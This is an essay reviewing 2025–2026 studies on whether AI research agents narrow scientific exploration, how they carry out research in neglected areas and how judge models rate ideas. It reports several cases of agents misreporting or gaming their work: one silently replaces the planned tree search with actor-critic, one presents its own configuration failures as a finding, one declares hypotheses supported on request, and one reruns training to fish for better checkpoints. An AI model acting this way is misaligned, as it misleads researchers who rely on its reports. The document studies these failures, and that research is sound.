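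Using several models instead of one adds less variety than one might hope. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they gave models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it, and asked for a new idea. The average similarity between the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from different companies, was 0.83. Their similarity to the published paper's idea was 0.72 and 0.78, respectively.

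### When people are still involved

Narrowing is weaker when people use AI to develop their own ideas. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found that AI made the work slightly more alike, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). Publication bias did not explain the effect, which was stronger when the task limited what counted as a sensible idea than when people could think freely. Research proposals are probably limited in this way. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was also small but significant in studies of creative work outside the laboratory.

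The effect can be much larger when the model works alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from AI in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, with effects from d = 0.38 to d = 5.54. Those figures are based on text similarity, which can exaggerate the gap because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model may describe a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope in nearly the same sentences. Deng and colleagues found that such measures made the gap between people and AI look two to three times as large as a count of categories did. Even after a correction of that size, the higher figures would be well above the effect for people working with AI. Automated AI researchers working alone could therefore narrow research more than AI assistants do today.

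All of this can be true even if the individual ideas are good. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found no significant difference in creative performance between people and generative AI.

### A test with 219,655 research ideas

In the largest study of research agents, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) divided 12 scientific fields into 155 research areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 in one area, and had to propose a novel research idea. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

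Tang and Yang tested five agent frameworks, each with five models. The simplest framework is a single prompt. In AIScientist, the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own idea. ResearchAgent works through the problem, the method and the experiment in separate stages. Agent Laboratory sets up a conversation between a simulated postdoc and a simulated doctoral student, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the single prompt could search for more papers, but only ones that existed at the time of the starting papers. The models were GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

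To compare proposals with papers, they had a language model extract the research question and method from every text in a common format, and then computed an embedding e for each. *Exploration breadth* is the average distance between all pairs of n ideas in the same area,

2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

All embeddings have length 1, so eᵢ · eⱼ is their cosine similarity. *Exploration distance* is 1 − e · c, where c is the normalised average of the five starting papers' embeddings. Two further measures concern popularity and citations:

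| Measure | What it captures | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | How much the ideas in one area differ from one another | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Exploration distance | How far an idea is from its five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier alignment | Share of the next year's most frequent keywords that the ideas cover | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Potential impact | Citation score of the most similar human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

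The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. Those in the other rows are follow-on papers, meaning later papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers.

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. The gap appeared with every framework and every model. Combining ideas from different models did not close it, as the average distance between them was 0.570, still below the human figure. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, had the narrowest spread, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields in which the AI ideas were more spread out than the human papers, and the difference of 0.008 was not statistically significant. Even there, the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than human work did.

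Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, but had the lowest breadth of any framework, 0.541. The agents apparently moved away from their sources but arrived at similar ideas, which shows why it matters to distinguish how similar ideas are to each other from how close they are to their sources.

Tang and Yang also checked whether each idea introduced a question or a method that was missing from its five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new research question, while 90.4% had a new method. One set of starting papers was about learning from graphs, and included a paper on random walks and another on polynomial methods. The single prompt combined these two in "PolyWalker", and ResearchAgent did the same in "PolyWalk-LR". AIScientist instead used selective state-space models, which weren't in the five papers but were already attracting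 a lot of attention. Tang and Yang's test would count this method as new, so an idea can pass the test without being neglected.

A preference for new methods over new questions need not hurt neglected ideas. In 2000, for example, deep neural networks were an unpopular method for image recognition, a very familiar question. The percentages are also rough. When three language models repeated the check, they all agreed on 74% of the labels for questions and 78% of those for methods. The classification covered only the AI ideas, so it is unclear how many human papers would have passed the same test.

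The gaps in breadth and distance may be smaller than they look. Each AI idea draws on five papers, and blends of several papers tend to lie closer together than the papers themselves, just as averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. The agent was also told to build on all five papers, while a follow-on paper only had to cite one of them and could be about something else entirely. The common format removes some differences in wording, but embeddings are still an imperfect measure of meaning. The study also mostly describes small models, since GPT-5.4 accounted for only about 1% of the runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Still, nothing in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol results suggests that stronger models solve the problem.

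### Do the ideas follow fashion?

Tang and Yang's measure of frontier alignment comes closest to testing whether AI ideas follow popular topics. For each field, they took the 10% of keywords that appeared most often in the next year's papers and calculated what share of them the AI ideas mentioned. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, while people covered 36.5%. Agents that simply chased fashionable topics should have covered more than people did. The potential impact scores also suggest that the agents weren't simply chasing fashion, because ideas that crowded into the most celebrated areas should have had highly cited neighbours.

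This is evidence against the simplest version of the amplification hypothesis, but it is weaker than it looks. Frontier alignment measures the share of a field's popular keywords that a set of ideas covers, so a narrow set scores low however fashionable it is. If a field has 100 popular keywords and every agent writes about the same 20, the agents score 20%, even though everything they propose is in fashion. Comparing the share of the agents' keywords that were popular with the same share for people would be more informative. The measure also uses next year's keywords, so agents that follow last year's fashions would score badly. The impact figures are hard to compare too, because the human figure uses the papers' own citations, while the AI figure uses the citations of each idea's 20 nearest papers. In a check on human papers, those two quantities had a correlation of only about 0.16.

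Chen and colleagues classified research ideas by the gap each one addressed and how it addressed it. Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. The main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the summaries of ideas from two of the models, but in only 2.35% of the summaries of human ideas. For "replace", theshares were 0.92% and 9.13%. The concepts that the models overused included in-context learning, multimodal generation and diffusion policies, all of which are active research topics. The researchers had prompted the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages connections, but the results were similar with other prompts and with summaries of the full papers. Switching on a thinking mode strengthened the tendency in both models tested, although reasoning models have produced a wider range of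 ideas in other experiments.

This suggests that models are conventional in a subtler way: they combine well-known components. That would produce plenty of ideas that nobody has published, but few that challenge the favoured approach. In 2000, a model with this habit would have been more likely to suggest combining a neural network with a support vector machine than getting rid of the support vector machine.

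Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of topic is the easier part to fix. They compared equal numbers of AI proposals and human papers in the field of automated research. The human papers covered 200 different tasks, while agents that chose their own topics covered 36. Giving the agents a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, with their shares, raised this only to 39. With assigned topics, the agents covered 125 tasks, or 192 if they could also see one another's proposals. However, the experimenters assigned topics roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the literature. An organisation that did this with a large AI workforce would get much more variety, but would also preserve the share of work that already goes to popular topics.

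The agents still rarely proposed the same concrete approach as a human paper. Their proposals matched human ideas at only 18% of the rate at which human papers matched one another, and making the AI population up to 17 times larger hardly raised that rate. Reviewers who did not know the source of each text rated the unmatched AI proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for the matched ones and about 70 for human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not missed opportunities. However, nobody had tested those proposals, so they could in principle still include good neglected ideas that the reviewers underrated, just as reviewers in 2000 would probably have given a deep neural network a low score.

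## How well AI agents carry out research in thinly studied areas

Reviewers can only guess how an unusual proposal would turn out until someone does the research, and a neglected direction may be harder for an AI agent to work on than a popular one. A popular method comes with maintained software, worked examples and plenty of advice about common problems, whereas a neglected one may have only a few old papers, which usually leave out the failed settings and small tricks the researchers learned. In 2000, an agent could have found plenty of help with support vector machines, but the few people still working on deep networks had probably left much of what they knew about training them unwritten.

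### Crowded and sparse topics in economics

The most direct evidence comes from economics. In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, AI agents carry out whole studies of the effects of public policies, from fetching the data to writing the paper. Their papers compete in a tournament with human papers from leading economics journals. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) tested whether papers on crowded topics did better, using 981 of the AI papers and 41 human papers.

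To measure crowding, Zampa turned the abstract of each paper into an embedding and found its 100 nearest neighbours in a collection of about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. Each neighbour counts for less the further away it is, and the paper's density score is the average over all 100:

S = (1/100) × Σ exp((sⱼ − 1) / 0.1),

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the paper and neighbour j. A neighbour with a similarity of 1 counts as 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts as only 0.05. A paper therefore scores high if many others are about nearly the same thing, and low if even its nearest neighbours are some way off.

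Among the AI papers, density scores one standard deviation higher were associated with tournament ratings 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 83.1), after adjusting for how many matches each paper had played and what share were against AI papers. This is a modest advantage, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 56% of the time. An agent could close very little of the gap with human papers by moving to a busier topic, since human papers had an average rating of 1743 and AI papers 1263, a difference at which the human paper should win about 94% of the time.

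Among the human papers, the same difference in density was associated with only 10.8 more points, which was not statistically significant. Zampa takes this as a hint about the cause. Crowding should help AI papers in particular if agents do better work where there is more to imitate, but it should help human papers as well if the judge favors familiar topics. The judge was itself a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so a bias of this kind is quite possible.

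The argument is weaker than it sounds. With only 41 human papers, the confidence interval runs from −34.3 to 56.0. That range includes 45, so crowding may help human papers just as much as AI papers. Zampa's direct test of whether crowding mattered more for AI papers was inconclusive with Elo ratings, but showed a difference with a more cautious score that penalizes uncertain ratings. The human papers also came from top journals, where a paper on an obscure topic probably had to be unusually good to get in, which could hide a penalty for obscurity. In the argument's favor, the judge had instructions to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which should have helped papers in sparse areas.

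Crowded topics may also have better public data, in which case people would find sparse topics harder too. All three causes probably contribute. Which one is largest matters because a biased judge would be fairly easy to replace, whereas weak research would require better agents and missing data would require someone to collect it. Zampa gathered the ratings in April 2026 and does not name the models that wrote the papers, so we can't tell from the ratings whether stronger models depend less on a crowded literature.

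### Falling back on familiar methods

AI agents could do weaker work in unfamiliar areas if they fall back on popular tools. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts at the AI lab Lossfunk to have agents take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. Three attempts failed. One recurring problem was that the agents replaced specialised tools with popular ones, even when their instructions ruled this out. Trehan and Chopra call this bias on training data.

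In a project on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, an AI agent kept installing a well-known but unmaintained DeepMind software library, even though the agent's instructions named an alternative. Whenever an unrelated error came up, the agent blamed the alternative and switched back to the DeepMind library.

Another attempt ended up without its central method. The idea was to combine a world model, which learns to predict how an environment responds to actions, with differentiable tree search, which looks several moves ahead and can be trained by backpropagation. This area was thinly studied. One of the two papers behind the idea was a withdrawn conference submission, and an expert whom Trehan and Chopra consulted called the combination a genuine research gap. The first version completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. Instead of working around the time limit, Claude Code dropped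 the tree search and rewrote the program as an actor-critic system, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another rates them.

Trehan and Chopra count this as drift from the plan, not as training-data bias, but the agent drifted towards something familiar. A second agent checking the results noticed that the program no longer matched its name. Without that check, a reader might have concluded that somebody had tested tree search. The Berkeley students of 1981 also returned to their usual methods when their neural network ran too slowly, but they did so knowingly.

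These are four attempts with models from 2025, so they show that the failure happens, but not how often. A later experiment by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gives some idea of how much agents rely on existing code. It asked two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and social policy. When the agents had the original code, they reproduced every coefficient except one, which appears to be a misprint. When they instead had the data and a description of the methods, they exactly matched about 1% or fewer of the coefficients. Claude Code still got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex did so for 78%.

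Much of the trouble came from the published study, which did not mention four choices about how to prepare the data. A person would presumably have had the same trouble. But an agent that revives an idea from a 1995 paper will often lack such details, and a small undocumented choice can matter more in a neural network than in a regression. For example, starting weights that are too small can make a deep network look useless.

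### Giving up after a small test

Agents also abandon ideas too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the research question of a paper that is not yet public and that paper's authors review the result. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, including an extension. The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

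The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and used hundreds of hours of computing time on real experiments. Their hypotheses were also reasonable, and the reviewers noted that these hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents rejected them after tests on datasets too small to be conclusive. In the study of personas, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours, having got some basic positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. In the study of tables, the agent discarded one hypothesis after another and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing worked. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

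Neither agent ran out of resources, since each used about 40% of its token budget or less. They made things worse by starting with the most ambitious and novel hypothesis, because they then abandoned their boldest ideas first and ended up with the weakest. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Together, these habits are dangerous for a neglected idea. Hinton and his colleagues gave up on backpropagation in much the same way in 1981.

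Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem does not seem specific to Claude. The questions were new but did not come from neglected fields. Language models in particular get enormous attention, so a thin literature cannot explain these results. The agents apparently struggle with open-ended research in general, and in a neglected field they would also lack code and advice to draw on.

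Agents can give up even on an idea that is known to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Epoch then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing the human method. Fable 5.1 began to implement that method but abandoned it after several negative results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version of the method, but fell short of the original.

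This was only one invention, but it poses a problem for the rescue hypothesis. Even an agent given a good neglected idea might fail to make it work and report that the idea was bad.

Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average and did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made the same mistake when testing an unpopular method could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

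Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's tasks are not a sample of neglected research either. But work on a neglected idea is open-ended, and the October models were better at suggesting promising directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

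### Evidence that agents try varied methods

The best evidence on the other side comes from the main experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. They had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Because 73 human teams had already tested this using the same data, they could compare the AI runs with 20 of those teams. A human team ran 16 versions of the analysis on average, a Codex run 18 and a Claude Code run 53. No AI version exactly matched a human one, but the AI estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. In 60% of its runs, Claude Code tried a measure based on changes in immigration, which only 10% of the human teams used. Codex's statistics were more conventional, with ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs.

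Once someone has assigned an idea, separate copies of a model may explore it quite thoroughly, which goes against the worry that ten copies will all run the same quick test. This is consistent with AI proposals being narrow, because choosing a question and choosing how to analyse it are different decisions.

This may not carry over well to neglected ideas, though. The question was well studied, and the agents were given the data and could search the web. Most of the 53 versions were variations on accepted statistical methods. A regression takes seconds, so an agent loses little time by running another, whereas testing a new way of training a neural network can take hours.

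An agent told to make a neglected idea succeed could also report success that its own results don't support. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. In Epoch's invention experiment, Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", in its own words.

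### What newer models may change

Some of these failures are already becoming less common. The Lossfunk agents struggled to install the right library in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.8 overcame all but one technical obstacle without help in the shadow evaluations. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

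Other tests show quick progress too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure.

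However, making a script faster has a clear score, and an agent can check after every change whether it helped. A neglected idea may score worse for a long time before it scores better. The habit of stopping too early has outlasted the trouble with software. It appeared in Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and in Fable 5.1 in October. More persistence might be fairly easy to train, or to require by giving every idea a minimum budget. The shadow evaluations set a minimum time for exploration, but a second AI agent could waive it, and both agents still settled too soon.

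It is unclear whether newer models will need less literature to work from. To find out, researchers would have to give the same agent equally difficult problems in a crowded field and a neglected one, and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

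## How ideas are judged, and why ideas that start out worse are dropped

A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers could not have people read every proposal and result, so it would need an automatic way to decide which work continues. It could train a model to imitate the taste of human scientists, use a general-purpose *judge model* (a language model that scores or ranks ideas or papers), or run the experiment and use a measured score, such as an error rate. The choice matters for neglected ideas because these methods can rate the same idea differently. In 2000, reviewers would have been sceptical of a paper on neural networks for reading handwritten digits, even though the error rates of such networks were as low as any other method's.

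### What scientists look for in an idea

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of what scientists think of AI-generated ideas. The team contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A language model extracted the puzzle that each paper addressed, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing the scientist would be to adopt them. The survey drew 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They were a small fraction of those invited, but they resembled the others on every characteristic the team could check.

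The survey shows what makes a scientist prefer one idea to another. If Δ stands for the difference between an idea and the average of the ideas that the same scientist rated, the main results are roughly

Δadoption = 0.31 Δprobability + 0.13 Δfeasibility + 0.12 Δnovelty + 1.28 Δsimilarity,

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the AI's idea and the scientist's own. One extra point for probability therefore counts for more than two extra points for novelty. An idea that is 0.2 closer to the scientist's own gains about as much as one that is two points more novel.

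Some of this is reasonable. The researchers had presumably tested their own hypotheses already, so they had grounds for thinking that a similar one was true. They did rate similar ideas as more probable, and also as less novel. But the coefficient of 1.28 was estimated after controlling for those ratings. A neglected idea would tend to do worse because most researchers would find it both unlike their own work and unlikely to succeed.

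The survey left out arXiv, the site where most machine-learning preprints appear, so it provides little direct evidence about AI researchers. The preference for probable ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, and Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed biomedical experiments cost more. AI research has both cheap small tests and very expensive training runs, so it could follow either pattern. It also matters whose taste a laboratory copies, because highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower.

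The range of ideas that reach a judge may be growing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied hypotheses than ordinary chat models, though Bao and colleagues could not establish whether these hypotheses were more or less varied than people's. However, every model proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that something has no effect) than people did. Such claims can be important in machine learning too, for example the claim that deep networks with rectified units had little need of layer-by-layer training.

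### How well models imitate scientists' taste

General-purpose judge models predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues gave three of them the same instructions as the scientists, and no correlation with the human ratings was above 0.35. The models' scores also bunched in the upper middle of the scale, even when the instructions encouraged extreme scores. This may not hurt neglected ideas, because a judge that barely distinguishes between ideas would not single out the unpopular ones for rejection. But a judge model can also be biased, and Zampa could not rule out that the one in the economics tournament favoured crowded topics.

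Training on the ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues took pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to predict which one had the higher score. In biology it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model, a type of model whose scores are used to train other models, was right 49% of the time for novelty, about the same as guessing. For comparison, when two reviewers judged the same pair of conference submissions, they agreed on which was better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers, mostly in other fields, but it suggests that a model can learn a good part of scientists' taste.

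A model trained on scientists' ratings would also learn their prejudices. A laboratory could correct for some of these by giving novelty more weight than the scientists did, because the model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately. A shared belief that a certain method will never work would be harder to correct, because it is already reflected in the probability ratings.

### Training taste on citations

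Asking thousands of scientists is expensive, whereas citations are free. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train two kinds of model. The first, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and about the same date, and predicts which has more citations. It learned from 720,341 such pairs, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training raised the larger version's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, newer than any in the training data, the trained model scored 83.1%.

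The second model, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas that the judge prefers. It reads a highly cited paper and writes a group of G follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and the reward for idea i is the share of its rivals that it beats:

rᵢ = (number of ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1).

Training makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. After training, a panel of three other language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. This shows only that language models prefer those ideas, because nobody carried them out to see whether they work.

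A reward like this could turn popularity into a target. Suppose such a model had been trained in 2000, and one group of eight ideas about image recognition contained seven improvements to kernel methods and one neural network. If the judge predicted that the neural network would get the fewest citations, that idea would lose all seven comparisons and receive a reward of 0, while the other seven would average 4/7, or 0.57. Each round like this would make the model less likely to propose neural networks, until it hardly ever did. This could happen even if the judge's predictions were correct, because papers on an unpopular method often do get fewer citations while it stays unpopular.

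Tong and colleagues paired papers by field and date so that the judge could not simply favour busy fields. When they also matched papers by topic, or by author and institution, training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judge has therefore learned more than which subjects are fashionable, and this may even help a good but obscure paper that shares some general quality with well-cited ones.

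Slow recognition is harder to handle. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years, so a sleeping beauty could have a very high impact. But the training labels count only the citations received so far, so Karl Pearson's 1901 paper would have lost most of its comparisons with other papers for a century. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

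Accuracy on pairs also gives every pair the same weight, even though a few papers receive far more citations than the rest, as *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) notes. A judge could therefore be right about 83% of pairs and still misjudge the handful of papers that later change a field.

### Likely to be pursued and worth pursuing

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Khosrowi explains why accurate predictions of this kind are not enough. A laboratory wants to know whether an idea is worth pursuing, but nobody can observe that directly, so developers train a system on outcomes they can observe, such as citations, experts' ratings, or whether two concepts later appear together in a paper. Those outcomes depend partly on merit, but also on funding, how visible the earlier work is, and which researchers know one another. A system has to account for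 all of these factors to predict well. If it then recommends the research it predicts, it treats what scientists will probably do as what they ought to do.

The predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If researchers follow a recommendation, the research happens and the system looks accurate, whether or not the idea was any good. Khosrowi points out that recommendations could speed up research that would have happened anyway, open up directions that people would have missed, or prevent wasted effort. They could also steer people into worthless projects or away from worthwhile ones. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what researchers would have done without the system, which accuracy figures don't measure.

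For example, a system that predicted in 2000 that kernel methods would keep growing would have been right for most of a decade, and for longer if enough laboratories had acted on the prediction.

One response is to build systems that look for promising ideas that people are unlikely to try. Khosrowi discusses one for materials science and medicine, but objects that an idea isn't worth pursuing just because nobody else would pursue it. That seems correct, given how many neglected ideas come to nothing. The argument is less convincing as a case against AI in particular, since funding committees and reviewers also confuse popularity with merit, and their decisions shape what gets done. But committees disagree with one another, so a proposal that fails with one may succeed with the next, whereas a single model used everywhere would reject it every time.

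Khosrowi does not offer an independent standard of what is worth pursuing. In machine learning, experiments can partly supply one.

### The digit test

The best-known test of the kernel era was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The neural networks that did best on it were *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they can detect a stroke in the same way wherever it appears. LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, reported that the convolutional network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when its training data included distorted copies of the digits. The best support vector machine of about that time also misclassified 0.8%.

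Both methods then improved. In 2002, DeCoste and Schölkopf, in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, announced the lowest error so far, with a support vector machine. A year later, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, took the record back with a convolutional network. They had trained it on digits that a program had warped to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, collected the published results, including these:

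| Date | Convolutional networks | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|
| About 1998 | 0.7% (three networks combined) | 0.8% |
| 2002 | No new record | 0.56% |
| 2003 | 0.42% | No new record |
| By 2006 | 0.42% | 0.42% |

These gaps are tiny. With 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.8% has a standard error of √(0.008 × 0.992 / 10,000), or about 0.09 percentage points, so the results from 1998 amount to a tie. The network of 2003 made 14 fewer mistakes than the support vector machine of 2002. Keysers repeatedly resampled the test images and estimated a 96% probability that the network was better. But he warned that MNIST had no separate images for tuning, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods to the test images. He concluded that the learning algorithm seemed to matter somewhat less than how a system coped with variations in handwriting.

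A laboratory that judged ideas only by these scores would have treated neural networks better than reviewers did. According to Simard and colleagues, the organisers of the NIPS conference pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely. So there was some truth in the joke that Malik remembered. The papers on neural networks may have been weaker on average, but neural networks were not behind other methods on MNIST.

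The scores were still no reason to commit heavily to neural networks. Researchers could not tell from a tie on small images of digits which method would do better on millions of photographs. People misread about 0.2% of the digits, so by 2003 there was hardly any room left for one method to score clearly better than the other.

A harder test, in LeCun (2006), *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, did separate the two methods. It used photographs of toy animals, people, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. With plain backgrounds, the support vector machine got 11.6% wrong and the convolutional network 5.8%. With cluttered backgrounds and objects that varied in position, size and contrast, they got 43.3% and 7.8% wrong. LeCun was a leading advocate of neural networks, and he gave the support vector machine only the raw pixels. Features designed by an expert would probably have helped it.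 But when he replaced the network's last layer with a support vector machine, the error on the cluttered photographs fell to 5.9%, so the support vector machine was evidently a good classifier once a neural network had learned which features to give it.

This result was available six years before AlexNet. A judge using hard tests might have noticed it, but on the most popular test the two methods looked almost equally good.

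### The arithmetic of a slow start

Neural networks were at least competitive on digits. Many new ideas start out clearly worse than the method they might replace, because that method has had years of improvement. Suppose that an incumbent scores 90 on some test and gains 0.5 points a year, while a challenger scores 80 and gains 2 points a year if people work on it. The challenger catches up after

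(90 − 80) / (2 − 0.5) = 6.7 years.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger, if people work on it | Challenger, if they drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 86 | 80 |
| 6.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80 |
| 10 | 95 | 100 | 80 |

A judge that looks only three years ahead drops the challenger, even if it predicts both scores perfectly. The decision then appears to have been right, because the gap has grown from 10 points to 13.3 by the time the challenger would have caught up. Anyone who revived the challenger at that point would need another 8.9 years to close the gap. If the judge instead compares average performance over the whole period, even a challenger that was never dropped needs 13.3 years to draw level, because it has to make up for the years it was behind.

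A small side project may not help either. If the challenger's progress is proportional to the work it gets, a tenth of the effort would improve it by 0.2 points a year, less than the incumbent gains. The challenger would fall further behind every year, and the evidence against it would grow.

A judge can still be sensible to be impatient. Nobody knows in advance that the challenger will gain 2 points a year, and most methods that score 80 will never reach 90. If one neglected idea in 50 is good, a laboratory that supports all 50 for seven years uses 350 project-years to find it. People rarely have the resources for this, so they drop nearly all ideas that start out worse, including the good one.

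### What automation could change

Faster research would shorten the wait. If AI made both methods improve ten times as fast, the challenger would catch up in eight months. At twice the speed, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would take 3.3 years. A laboratory willing to wait four years would then keep the challenger, while one willing to wait only three would drop it about four months before it caught up.

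This assumes that laboratories stay as patient as before. In a faster field, competitors release improvements sooner, and a company that used to plan three years ahead may plan only three months ahead. The benefit would disappear if the planning horizon shrank as much as the wait. It also assumes that automation helps both methods equally. AI agents may be better at improving the well-studied incumbent. If the incumbent gained 2 points a year with their help and the challenger gained no more than before, the challenger would never catch up.

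A judge could also look at how fast a method improves as it gets more data or computing power. Error rates often follow an approximate power law,

E = a N^(−b),

where N is the number of training examples and a and b are constants that differ between methods. Suppose that one method has an error of 0.8% with 60,000 examples, and every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by a fifth. Another starts at 1.0%, but every tenfold increase halves its error, a rule of thumb that Keysers cites for character recognition. A judge that compares current scores picks the first method. A judge that extends the two curves sees them cross at about 180,000 examples, and at 600,000 the second method is ahead by 0.5% to 0.64%.

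This matters most for a *scale-dependent innovation*, an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with training compute, so that small experiments understate it. Deep networks are a good example, and early experiments showed signs of how they scaled. In 1998, LeCun trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and concluded that more data would improve it further. Five years later, Simard and colleagues suggested that their networks beat similar older ones partly because computers had become about 30 times faster, which allowed hundreds of passes through the training data.

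AI researchers could routinely draw such curves for every neglected idea they test. This needn't take much compute, because three runs on an eighth, a quarter and half of the data together process fewer examples than one full run. Agents could also build harder tests when the usual one no longer separates the methods, as LeCun did using toys.

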